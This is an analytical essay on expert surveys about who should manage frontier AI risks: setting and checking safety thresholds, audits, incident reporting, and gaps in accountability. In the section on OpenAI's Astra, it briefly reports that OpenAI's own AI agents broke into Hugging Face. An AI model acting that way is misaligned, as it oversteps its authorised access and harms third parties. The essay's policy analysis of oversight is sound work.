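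Both groups appear elsewhere in the study, in a list of 14 industry sectors that the panel rated for vulnerability. Universities are under educational services. Civic and social organisations are under "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services", together with restaurants and hair salons. One panellist objected that this sector deserved a higher rating because it includes aid groups, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Panellists could rate the vulnerability of the sectors containing these groups, but not the groups' responsibility for managing AI risks, so the results are not evidence that experts want academics or civil society to have a small role.

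The panel's make-up may also have affected the ratings, since it's easier to assign duties to others than to oneself. Of the 227 experts who named their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The last two groups, which were rated most responsible, therefore made up about 9% of these experts.

Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, 17 people were from Asia and 2 were from Africa. What people expect of a regulator probably depends on the regulators they have known, and most of the panel may have had wealthy countries with established agencies in mind. It is hard to guess whether a more balanced panel would give governments higher or lower ratings. Experts elsewhere might trust their own governments less, but they might also want much more from the American and Chinese governments,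 which can regulate most of the leading companies.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a deployer by the study's definition, funded the study. The team reports that the bank reviewed the design but didn't influence data collection or analysis.

### The people most exposed are the least responsible

Vulnerability in the study consists of exposure, which is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity, which is how badly a failure would harm them. Users and affected people have the highest ratings and infrastructure providers the lowest, except on some risks, such as environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Developers are in between because lawsuits, regulators and a damaged reputation can hurt them, but other people suffer the direct harm.

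The panel therefore assigns the least responsibility to those with the most to lose. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Airline passengers, for example, die in crashes that only engineers, manufacturers and regulators can prevent. Passengers can accept this because aviation has mandatory standards, inspectors who enforce them and courts that award damages. The team argues that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI, so the public has little recourse and the responsible parties feel little pressure.

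Part of the gap follows from the definitions, which count both capability and causal influence towards responsibility. Affected stakeholders were selected because AI affects them, so they were likely to be rated high on vulnerability and low on responsibility. Users are a more informative case because they decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. One panellist held users primarily responsible when people hand over too many decisions to AI, and wanted better AI literacy.

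For the worst outcomes, the gap may be narrower than it looks. A panellist pointed out that recklessness at one AI company threatens employees at all the others, and that an engineered pandemic would also put the engineers' families at risk. The same panellist argued that developers still underinvest in safety because the first company to succeed keeps the profits, while everyone shares the harm.

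### How competition could weaken both groups at once

A company may have a financial reason to neglect a responsibility that its own staff accept. Suppose, to use invented figures, that three more months of safety testing would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, of which only $100 million would fall on the company. The delay would leave the world $4 billion better off overall but the company $900 million worse off. The company would lose even more if a rival used the three months to take its customers. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others bear the losses.

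A government could change this calculation by making the company pay for the harm or insure against it, or by forbidding release until the tests are complete. However, Saeri and colleagues argue that competition also weakens governments. Competing companies have a reason to press for weaker rules, or to offer self-regulation instead, which may then fail. One panellist added that a change in the political climate can redirect a government body, citing the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. States also compete with each other, and a government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to regulate them lightly.

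In that case the two main safeguards may fail together. If, for example, developers and governments each let a dangerous release through one time in five, both would fail one time in 25 if their failures were independent. If the same race caused both failures, they could coincide as often as one time in five, in which case the second safeguard would add nothing.

The argument is plausible, but the ratings don't test it, because nobody asked the panellists whether competition between companies weakens regulators. They did mention race pressures in their comments, and they rated competitive dynamics and governance failure as severe risks. They also estimated that the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics would fall from about 17% to 7% if organisations and governments made pragmatic efforts, one of the largest drops in the study. The panel therefore seems to think that a race can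 be managed with effort. The scenario assumes that effort, but Saeri and colleagues doubt that organisations and governments will try hard enough without outside pressure.

A dissenting panellist thought that industry could make the race less intense fairly easily, because no developer wants an accident that turns the public against AI, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. The panellist suggested that companies could set up a jointly owned insurer, police each other through it and agree on minimum standards, with a few nudges from government. The panellist was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

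MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the findings, presents the need for enforced rules as the experts' own view. Many panellists probably do hold that view, since some argued for regulation in their comments and many are among the paper's 188 authors. But the panellists weren't asked which measures would work or should be adopted, so there is no count of how many favour, say, mandatory insurance over voluntary standards. The study also didn't measure what companies currently do. According to MIT Sloan, the team will next examine public documents from AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses match the experts' level of concern.

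### Whether shared responsibility protects anyone

For many risks, several actors have at least moderate ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest this could be a strength, because it may provide what engineers call defence in depth, where several safeguards are used so that one catches what another misses. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse to help a criminal with an attack. If the model helps anyway, the company that runs the product may notice the strange requests and close the account. If that company ignores such abuse, its cloud provider can cut it off, and a regulator can fine firms that never checked for it.

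They also see a possible weakness, an "accountability sink", where so many actors share a responsibility that none of them really holds it. A panellist commenting on discrimination described how this could happen. Many specialised developers switch on their cloud platform's bias detection tool and trust that it works, while the platform decides how good the tool is and what it costs. This looks like two layers of protection, but the developer has stopped checking because the platform checks, so if the tool is poor there may be no protection at all.

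Which of the two happens seems to depend less on the number of actors than on whether each has a definite task. A panellist who has worked for a deployer gave an example of how to divide the tasks for privacy. The deployer decides what data to collect, how long to keep it, who may see it and which suppliers to use, while the model and infrastructure companies should provide the deployer with safe default settings and technical safeguards. After a leak, an investigator could use that list to work out who had failed, but couldn't do so from a row of 4s and 5s.

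Saeri and colleagues conclude that general-purpose developers and governance actors should keep the primary responsibility, and that everyone else should add protection without replacing that responsibility. They concede that their data can't show how best to hold any of these actors to account. Their conclusion leaves two groups in charge, so each needs its own list of tasks. Otherwise a developer can release a model because no regulator objected, while the regulator assumes the developer would have held back anything dangerous.

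## A survey on who should set safety thresholds and check them

The MIT study assigned responsibility to developers and governance actors without dividing the work between them. A year earlier, Schuett and colleagues had asked respondents separately who should set a safety threshold, advise on it, check whether a system has passed it, be told about a breach, and find safeguards.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and OECD.AI, which handles AI policy at the OECD, produced the survey. They published the results in August 2025, grouping the 98 statements under 13 headings. Among participants who gave their sector, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. Participants who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, staff of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and a member of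 the British House of Lords.

### Four kinds of threshold

People disagree about what AI safety thresholds should measure, as well as where to set them. Schuett and colleagues asked about four main kinds of threshold.

A training compute threshold is a limit based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU set one at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, which the Trump administration later rescinded, set requirements for models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. The survey's respondents only weakly agreed that some thresholds should use training compute (mean agreement, M = 0.28), and their answers varied more on this statement than on any other. They agreed more strongly with using it to find systems that need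 a closer look (0.68), and they widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system's risks are unacceptable (1.20).

A capability threshold pairs a level of model capability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. At "High", a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at "Critical", it could open up new ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

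A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One would rule out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year and just meets that limit would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

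Respondents supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01) about equally. One type of threshold can also depend on another. Suppose a country will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than a thousand people. Engineers estimate that a model able to guide a novice through one difficult step in making a pathogen would raise the chance to 1 in 2,000, so that ability becomes the capability threshold. If no model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has come close to it, inspectors can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test first.

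Each step in this invented example needs a different kind of judgement. Voters or a parliament should decide what chance of a massacre is acceptable, but most members of parliament couldn't estimate how much a model adds to a novice's skill. An expert might therefore want legislators to set the risk threshold and engineers to set the capability threshold. The survey couldn't record that opinion, because its statements on who should set thresholds don't distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds.

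### Who should set them

| Thresholds should be set... | M |
|---|---|
| by stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| by governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| solely by governments | −0.42 |
| solely by AI companies for now, but eventually by governments | −1.03 |
| solely by AI companies | −1.43 |

The statement in favour of companies alone had the lowest mean in the survey, −1.43. At least 71.5% of respondents must have disagreed with it, because strong disagreement counts as −2 and the mean would be −1.43 if 71.5% disagreed strongly and everyone else was neutral. The share must be larger if some disagreed only somewhat or if anyone agreed. By the same reasoning (half the mean gives the minimum share), at least 54% supported stakeholder panels. For governments alone, the minimum share who disagreed is only 21%, so the mean doesn't show whether a majority did.

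Experts also rejected the statement that companies should do the job alone for now, with governments taking over later. Some may have disagreed because they want outsiders involved immediately, and others because they don't want governments to take over.

We can infer little from the mean of −0.03 for governments and companies together, since respondents could have been mildly split over this arrangement or mostly indifferent to it.

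The statement on stakeholder panels scored 1.11 points higher than the one on governments and companies, though the panels would also include both. Respondents may want academics, civil society and affected people to have a part in the decision. But the statement on governments and companies gives an example in which governments set outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds. Some respondents may have been happy for those two parties to decide, but not for companies to set the details.

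### Why a panel was the favourite

Respondents were very worried about conflicts of interest. The statement that these can influence how thresholds are set had a mean score of 1.54, the second highest in the survey. The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold had a mean of 1.44.

Suppose a company has a finished model that scores 48 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and reasonable people would put the limit anywhere between 40 and 60. A limit of 40 would delay the product for months, while a limit of 60 would not delay it. Even honest staff may find the arguments for 60 more convincing. The statement on downplaying risks covers this case because it includes companies that do so unintentionally.

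Worry about conflicts of interest explains the opposition to companies acting alone better than it explains the support for panels, because a panel dilutes those conflicts but doesn't remove them. Companies would have seats on the panel, and governments have interests of their own, such as wanting domestic companies to stay ahead. Part of the high score may also be due to the statement's mild wording, since conflicts of interest *can* influence almost any process.

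A different argument for panels came up in a later discussion, which the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, held at the AI Action Summit in 2025. Participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers, non-profit organisations and the EU's AI Office. The OECD reports that participants thought setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which relies heavily on value judgements that a precise number can hide. If that's right, companies would have no special authority to set thresholds even if they had no conflict of interest, because knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide what risk other people should bear.

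The survey's wording probably raised support for panels too. Three of the four competing statements contain the restrictive word "solely", but the statement on panels doesn't. A panel that includes everybody is also easy to support, since every respondent's preferred actor has a seat.

### Who has the last word on a panel

A hypothetical panel of ten must decide whether to adopt a strict threshold. The three company members and one of the two government members oppose it. The other government member, two academics, two civil society members and one representative of those affected support it.

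Someone who agreed with the statement could have had any of four kinds of "stakeholder panel" in mind. If a majority decides, the strict threshold passes by six votes to four. If the panel needs unanimity, any company can block the threshold. If the panel only advises a minister, the minister can ignore its advice, so the government in effect sets thresholds alone, which respondents mildly opposed (−0.42). If companies may choose whether to adopt the panel's recommendation, they make the final decision, which respondents rejected more firmly than anything else (−1.43).

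Schuett and colleagues suggest that creating such panels may require a structured process, but their survey included no statements on who appoints the members, how they vote or who pays them. Respondents did want government authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), so a government would have to give a panel's decisions legal force. They also wanted thresholds updated regularly to reflect the state of the art (1.47), which is difficult for a body that needs everyone's consent.

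### Who should give advice

Respondents wanted advice from nearly every group. Academic and research institutions had the highest mean (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the public (0.66).

Some differences in this ranking are too small to be meaningful. About 125 people answered each statement, and the standard deviations were at most about 0.9, so in a random sample each mean would have a margin of error of up to 0.16. The gap between civil society and intergovernmental organisations could easily be due to chance. The public's last place is more reliable, because its mean is 0.38 below the next group's.

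Some respondents wrote that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection is reasonable when deciding which test result shows that a model can help build a weapon, but weaker when deciding how much risk people will accept. An airline passenger can have a sensible opinion about acceptable risk without knowing how a jet engine works.

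The companies' score is consistent with the −1.43 for setting thresholds alone. Companies know more about their models than anyone else, and a decision-maker can use that knowledge without letting them decide. The statement they were scored on here also explicitly assumed that somebody else sets the thresholds.

The 1.43 for academics reflects support for their advice, which decision-makers may ignore, so it doesn't show that respondents wanted academics in charge. Respondents weren't asked whether academics or intergovernmental organisations should set thresholds by themselves, so the survey doesn't show how either would have compared with governments. The OECD is also an intergovernmental organisation, and it recruited most of those invited from its own expert network, which may have raised the score for intergovernmental organisations.

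### Who should check whether a system has passed one

The highest mean in the whole survey, 1.56, went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold. When it came to who should do the checking, respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state actors (0.89) and companies assessing themselves (0.79). The difference between the last two is too small to rank them. (Anyone who looks these results up should use the averages in the paper's text, because in its summary chart the titles of questions 10 to 12 seem to stand above the wrong statements.)

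Self-assessment by companies scored above zero, while companies setting thresholds alone scored −1.43. The statements differ in wording as well as in the job they describe, since the one on self-assessment doesn't contain "solely". A respondent could therefore support a company testing its own model first and an auditor checking the results afterwards. The survey had no statement that companies alone should do the checking.

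Another statement proposed that "unaccredited or accredited" third-party auditors should do the checking. It scored only 0.46 and was among the five that divided respondents most. Taken literally, it would allow everything that the statement on accredited third parties allows, so the drop of 0.82 presumably comes from letting unaccredited auditors in as well. Experts who want independent checks apparently also want someone to vouch for the checkers. The survey doesn't settle who that should be. If governments accredit the auditors, they get considerable influence over checking without doing any of it themselves, and if an industry association does, the conflict of interest returns. (Other surveys have asked more about audits, and some laws now deal with them.)

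Auditors also need information, most of which companies hold. Schuett and colleagues say it's still unclear what outsiders would require, but that it will probably include descriptions of the system, test results, details of safeguards such as cyber defences, and the thresholds themselves.

Access matters even more because respondents wanted checks at several points in a system's life. They most wanted them before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30), and somewhat less after deployment (1.04) or during training (0.83). They were roughly neutral on checks before training (0.46). Outsiders can test a public product as customers, but before release, and especially during training, they can check a model only if the company lets them in or the law requires it to.

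### Who should hear about a breach

| Threshold exceeded | Board of directors | Independent public body | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | not asked | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Capability | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

Respondents' answers depended more on the kind of threshold than on the recipient. A model that exceeds a compute threshold may only be large, but one that crosses a red line can do something respondents were told to regard as unacceptable. They also agreed that companies should make any kind of breach public (0.81).

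Governments came just behind independent public bodies each time. The gaps are small, and they are hard to interpret because the statements gave the EU AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission and an "AI Safety Institute" as examples of independent bodies. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the British institute belongs to a government department. Respondents may have preferred specialist agencies to politicians without necessarily wanting to keep the information from the state.

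The board's first place is also less significant than it seems, because the board is part of the company and informing it gives outsiders no information. Informing the board does make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody warned them.

Respondents also agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if it can't find adequate safeguards for a model that has passed a capability threshold (0.83), and they agreed more strongly for red lines (1.27). This makes pausing the company's duty but doesn't specify who could force it to pause if it refused. Respondents were neutral (0.00) on a statement that current risk estimates are too unreliable to justify strict rules, such as an automatic ban on deployment above a risk threshold.

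### Who should find the safeguards

Respondents to the thresholds survey neither agreed nor disagreed, on average, that companies should have the primary responsibility for identifying and implementing adequate mitigations. The mean was 0.48, and with a standard deviation of 0.92 the statement was the fourth most disputed in the survey. The MIT panel, by contrast, gave developers a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for almost every risk.

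Part of the explanation may be that the statement combines two tasks, identifying adequate safeguards and implementing them. Hardly anyone but the developer can implement safeguards inside a model, because nobody else can retrain it or control its weights. But the survey defines a capability threshold as a capability and the mitigations that would be adequate for it, so whoever identifies adequate safeguards is setting part of the threshold. Respondents firmly opposed letting companies do that alone.

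The developer of a model that can find security flaws might decide that filtering suspicious requests is enough, while an independent institute might also require customers to prove their identity before getting access. The developer would build the safeguards in either case, but it would have much less power if the institute decided which ones were adequate. A respondent who wanted the institute to decide and the developer to build could have answered the survey's statement with anything from mild agreement to mild disagreement.

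Respondents also agreed that it's still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for each level of capability (1.13). That is a reason not to let an interested party decide. Still, they wanted companies to have incentives to improve mitigations and develop new ones (1.20). Schuett and colleagues point out that companies employ many safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions. So experts seem to want companies to do much of the work, but many hesitate to give them primary responsibility for it.

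### Who dropped out, and what the public consultation added

All questions were optional, and fewer people answered as the survey went on. About 160 responded to the first question, 126 to 128 to the statements on setting thresholds, and about 115 to those on checking and safeguards. If people who dislike thresholds tended to stop sooner, the later averages come from a group more favorable to thresholds. Four participants objected that the format didn't suit diverse viewpoints, and some questioned in their comments whether thresholds suit AI at all. Nobody had to say whether thresholds should exist, so the results are best read as views on who should deal with thresholds if they exist.

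The OECD also held a public consultation from July to October 2024, partly to catch opinions that the survey might miss. Anybody with an account at Google or a similar service could post, and 45 people took part, including one under the apparent pseudonym Herp Derpingson. The participants weren't a cross-section of the public. They included Bengio and Heim, who also answered the survey, and Francesca Rossi, who co-chairs the OECD expert group on whose behalf the call went out.

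OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked six questions, none of them about who should set thresholds. One asked which strategies "governments or companies" can use to identify and set them, and the wording implies that one of the two will do it. Even so, 12 participants stressed the need for expert assessment and 8 the need to consult the public. One aim was to avoid regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators. Two participants thought companies should be responsible for testing, with formal accountability. For systems that exceed a threshold, 15 proposed continuous monitoring and testing, 13 wanted accountability and liability requirements, and 5 wanted third parties to evaluate the systems through licensing or certification.

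These numbers count participants who raised a point unprompted. Five of the 45 mentioned third-party evaluation, but the other 40 weren't necessarily against it. The consultation is therefore better for finding ideas than for measuring support, and some of its ideas would change who has to do the work. For example, 14 participants proposed thresholds based on how and where people use a system and how many users it reaches. Deployers, the firms that put the model into products, would know this best, but none of the survey's statements on setting or checking thresholds mentions them.

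The consultation supported the survey's main finding on training compute. Twenty-five participants called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed using them.

### Who sets thresholds in practice

In late 2026, companies still decide for themselves which capabilities are too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and 16 AI companies committed to setting risk thresholds, but the OECD noted at the time that voluntary commitments by companies aren't enforceable.

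OpenAI set a safety threshold, judged that its own model Astra had met it, and told the public. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and prepares for them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. Respondents to the survey would probably have welcomed the public disclosure, but they wanted others to help set thresholds and judge whether models meet them.

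*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, between the two announcements, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after Astra had come close to the critical threshold. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI has also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing needs. But a company that can change its own thresholds could also loosen one when a model is close to it.

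According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group may review the company's safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company also says it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. These internal checks are close to what respondents wanted when they agreed that boards should hear about breaches, but they aren't independent verification.

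Legislators have mostly set compute thresholds. A company can exceed the EU's threshold tenfold if it meets the obligations that crossing it triggers. In effect, the law identifies the models that deserve attention, and companies' own frameworks largely determine which capabilities are grounds for stopping. Of the arrangements in the survey, this is closest to the one in which governments set outer bounds and companies fill in the details. Respondents had no clear opinion on that arrangement.

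Two proposals from November 2026 would change this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he put the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed value until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The article mentions no other developer agreeing to this. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

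A perplexity limit would have some of the weaknesses that experts saw in compute thresholds. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. The survey's respondents valued verifiability by outsiders most, but a perplexity limit would also be difficult to check. OpenAI measured its figures on text from its internal codebase, which outsiders can't normally see, and other developers use different data.

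The other proposal would take the decision away from companies. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, outlines principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that government agencies or authorised third parties would test the models, which fits the survey's results on checking. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Amodei proposes no values for them. If the agency decided alone, this would be the government-only arrangement that respondents mildly opposed, but a law could also require it to consult a panel or share the decision with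 one.

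## Surveys on what developers should do and what outsiders should check

The thresholds survey asked experts who should do each job. Other surveys have asked experts to rate safety measures, and the wording of a measure usually specifies who would do the work. For example, under the statement "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", the company would hire an outsider to do the audit.

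For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put that statement and 49 others to experts in April and May 2023. They invited 92 people, and 51 replied. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The "labs" are companies that want to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the team also counted Microsoft and Meta. Respondents answered on the same scale from −2 to 2 as in the thresholds survey, which Schuett also led.

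A majority of respondents agreed with every statement except one, that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Mean agreement (M) was above zero for all 50 statements and averaged 1.39. The table shows the five statements with the most support, the five with the least and some in between, sorted by who does the work.

| Who does the work | What AGI labs should do | M |
|---|---|---|
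| Company | Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 |
| Company | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 |
| Company | Restrict the use of powerful models after deployment | 1.80 |
| Company | Pause development if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 |
| Company | Notify parties whom a model will harm before deploying it | 0.89 |
| Company | Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.64 |
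| Company | Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 |
| Outsiders | Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 1.80 |
| Outsiders | Commission external red teams, who attack a model to find its faults | 1.76 |
| Outsiders | Commission third-party audits of how the company is governed | 1.34 |
| Outsiders | Let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 0.72 |
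| State receives information | Report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs | 1.72 |
| State receives information | Register large training runs in advance | 1.06 |
| State receives information | Notify a state body before deployment | 0.90 |

Seven of the 50 statements have outsiders examine a model or a company, three have a state body receive information, and the other 40 leave the work to the company, though a few could fit in more than one group. The seven average 1.42 and the 40 average 1.40, so respondents supported outside scrutiny about as strongly as the companies' own safety work. The three involving the state average 1.23, but they vary so much that their average is not very informative.

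### What a state body should hear, and when

Reporting accidents to state bodies scored 1.72, while notifying them before a deployment scored only 0.90. The state only receives information in both cases, so the timing or the kind of information must have mattered to respondents. An accident report describes something that went wrong, whereas a deployment notice may contain only the news that a new model is coming, and it isn't obvious what an official should do with that. The accident statement also included other labs among the recipients, but this probably didn't raise its score, since respondents cared least about labs notifying each other of deployments.

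Respondents supported registering large training runs only slightly more than giving notice of deployment. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues speculate that respondents didn't know which state body would be suitable, because the statement left this open. That doubt was reasonable in spring 2023, since Britain didn't set up its AI Safety Institute until November. The thresholds survey, a year and a half later, named possible recipients and specified what had gone wrong. Its respondents agreed more strongly that companies should tell governments when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.04) or a red line (1.26).

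Respondents had no such doubts about third-party audits before deployment. Of the 51, 43 strongly agreed with them, 7 somewhat agreed and one disagreed. They were much less keen on examination by rival labs (0.72), although rivals have some of the best-qualified people. A rival could learn trade secrets and would gain from a delayed release. So respondents seem to have wanted examiners who don't compete with the company, but not necessarily government officials.

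### How much agreement with an easy statement tells us

Many of these statements are hard to reject. One is that labs should apply "appropriate" safety restrictions, and another is that they should pause if a model has "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. A respondent who thinks no model before 2040 will be dangerous enough can agree with the second as strongly as one who wants a pause now. The survey also did not specify when labs should adopt a practice or what they should give up for it. An audit that takes two days and one that delays a product by six months would both fit the statement on audits.

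Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised agreement, and they call the result "a feature, not a bug", since practices with broad support can be made concrete later. That's fair if the aim is to find practices nobody objects to, but it's less helpful for finding out which ones matter most. 47 of 51 people strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, so that statement could hardly have scored higher, and the top five scores (1.76 to 1.90) are too close to rank. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

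The low scores are more informative. Respondents who agreed with almost everything else were less supportive of notifying rivals and avoiding big jumps in capability, so they weren't simply giving every item the same answer.

The panel was also small and fairly close-knit. About half of the respondents (25) worked at AGI labs, so they were rating duties for their own employers. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, and others included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord. The team acknowledges that it probably favoured people it already knew when choosing leading experts, and suggests that later surveys include specialists from aviation, nuclear power and safety engineering. These specialists may have stronger opinions on inspection because they have worked under it.

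### Which measures experts expect to work

In 2024, a different team asked 76 experts how effective various measures would be, which is a more demanding question than whether a company should adopt them. The survey covered 27 measures against the systemic risks of large general-purpose models, those above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. The experts rated each measure separately for four areas:

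- disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattacks
- damage to democratic processes such as elections
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

The panel included specialists in these areas as well as in AI safety. Before the main survey, 15 people at a workshop in California rated a longer list of 37 measures, and their ratings helped the team choose the final ones.

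The experts favored three measures most: risk assessments before deployment, third-party audits of models before deployment, and reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. In each of the four areas, more than 60% of the experts agreed that each of these measures would be effective, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures. The combinations are useful evidence because an expert can rate 20 measures highly but has to choose only a few to combine.

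For these three measures, the company assesses the risk, an auditor examines the model, and the company reports incidents to others, such as selected governments. Risk assessments and model audits also did very well in the 2023 survey, where incident reporting came tenth of 50. Two panels that were asked different questions therefore picked much the same measures, although the two lists drew on some of the same earlier papers.

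The 2024 survey's definition of "third-party" audits included audits by governments as well as by independent third parties, so a high rating doesn't indicate a preference for private firms over officials. An expert could also rate audits as effective at reducing the risk of a biological attack and still oppose a legal duty to have them, perhaps because small companies couldn't afford them.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists graded the safety efforts of eight leading companies from A+ to F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places, with Anthropic first in every domain, but the report found critical gaps in risk management and safety planning across the industry. The panel graded performance and wasn't asked who should be responsible for managing risks. The index is itself a modest outside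 check, but companies that get an F don't have to change anything.

### Do companies test while others check?

These surveys give good support to the view that outsiders should check the results when developers test their models and build safeguards. Of the 51 respondents, 50 supported outside audits of models, though respondents were lukewarm about notifying other labs. In the thresholds survey, verification by outsiders received the highest score.

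The first half has weaker support than it seems, because respondents had little chance to disagree with it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues took their 50 statements from labs' existing or planned practices, proposals in the literature and discussions with colleagues. In 40 of them, companies would do most of the work, because the team chose statements like that. No statement proposed that a public laboratory should run the dangerous capability tests instead of the company, so respondents could not say whether that would be better.

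Outsiders would also do the same kind of technical work as the company's own testers. An external red team, for example, tries to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a poison. The 2024 list separates two jobs that people often call auditing. In one, outsiders test the model themselves, with enough access to retrain it slightly and see what happens. In the other, they watch how well the company runs its own tests.

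Suppose a company's staff ask a model 500 questions about pathogens and conclude that it gives a novice no real help. An outsider who reviews the procedure can find that the questions were too easy or that nobody recorded 40 of the answers. If the outsider tests the model instead, they can find that it refuses all 500 questions in English but answers them in another language. Testing takes more skill and access than reviewing, but it doesn't rely on the company having asked the right questions.

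Safeguards are the responsibility that most clearly stays with companies, because companies control the models. But under one of the 27 measures, a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would set risk thresholds. Companies would monitor their models against these thresholds and prepare to halt development immediately if a model crossed one.

### A duty is not a mandate

An expert who wants AI companies to assess risks may still want someone else to decide which risks are acceptable and to punish companies that skip the assessments.

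Suppose two invented respondents, Ben and Carla, both strongly agree that a company should assess risks before deployment. Ben wants a national agency to license every large model, and the agency would need the assessment to decide on the licence. Carla wants the government to leave AI companies alone, but she thinks a sensible company looks after its customers. A panel of 50 people who answered like Ben would have the same mean score, 2, as a panel of 50 who answered like Carla.

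A survey can compare support for companies and governments only if it asks about both for the same task, for example by asking how far people agree that each should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The 2023 survey did not ask about giving governments any decisions. The thresholds survey did offer such alternatives, and its respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone. This doesn't show that opinion changed between 2023 and 2024, because people can agree that companies should test their models without agreeing that companies should set their own limits.

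Some of the 2023 experts seem to have wanted more than voluntary good practice. While the survey was open, 21 of those invited attended an online workshop on how to create such practices. One obstacle they identified was that a lab may be willing to give up profit for safety only if its competitors do too. Participants suggested that a third party could make sure labs keep to the agreed practices, and some wanted binding regulation or other outside pressure. Participants also warned that if a lab is open about a risk, its own account could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

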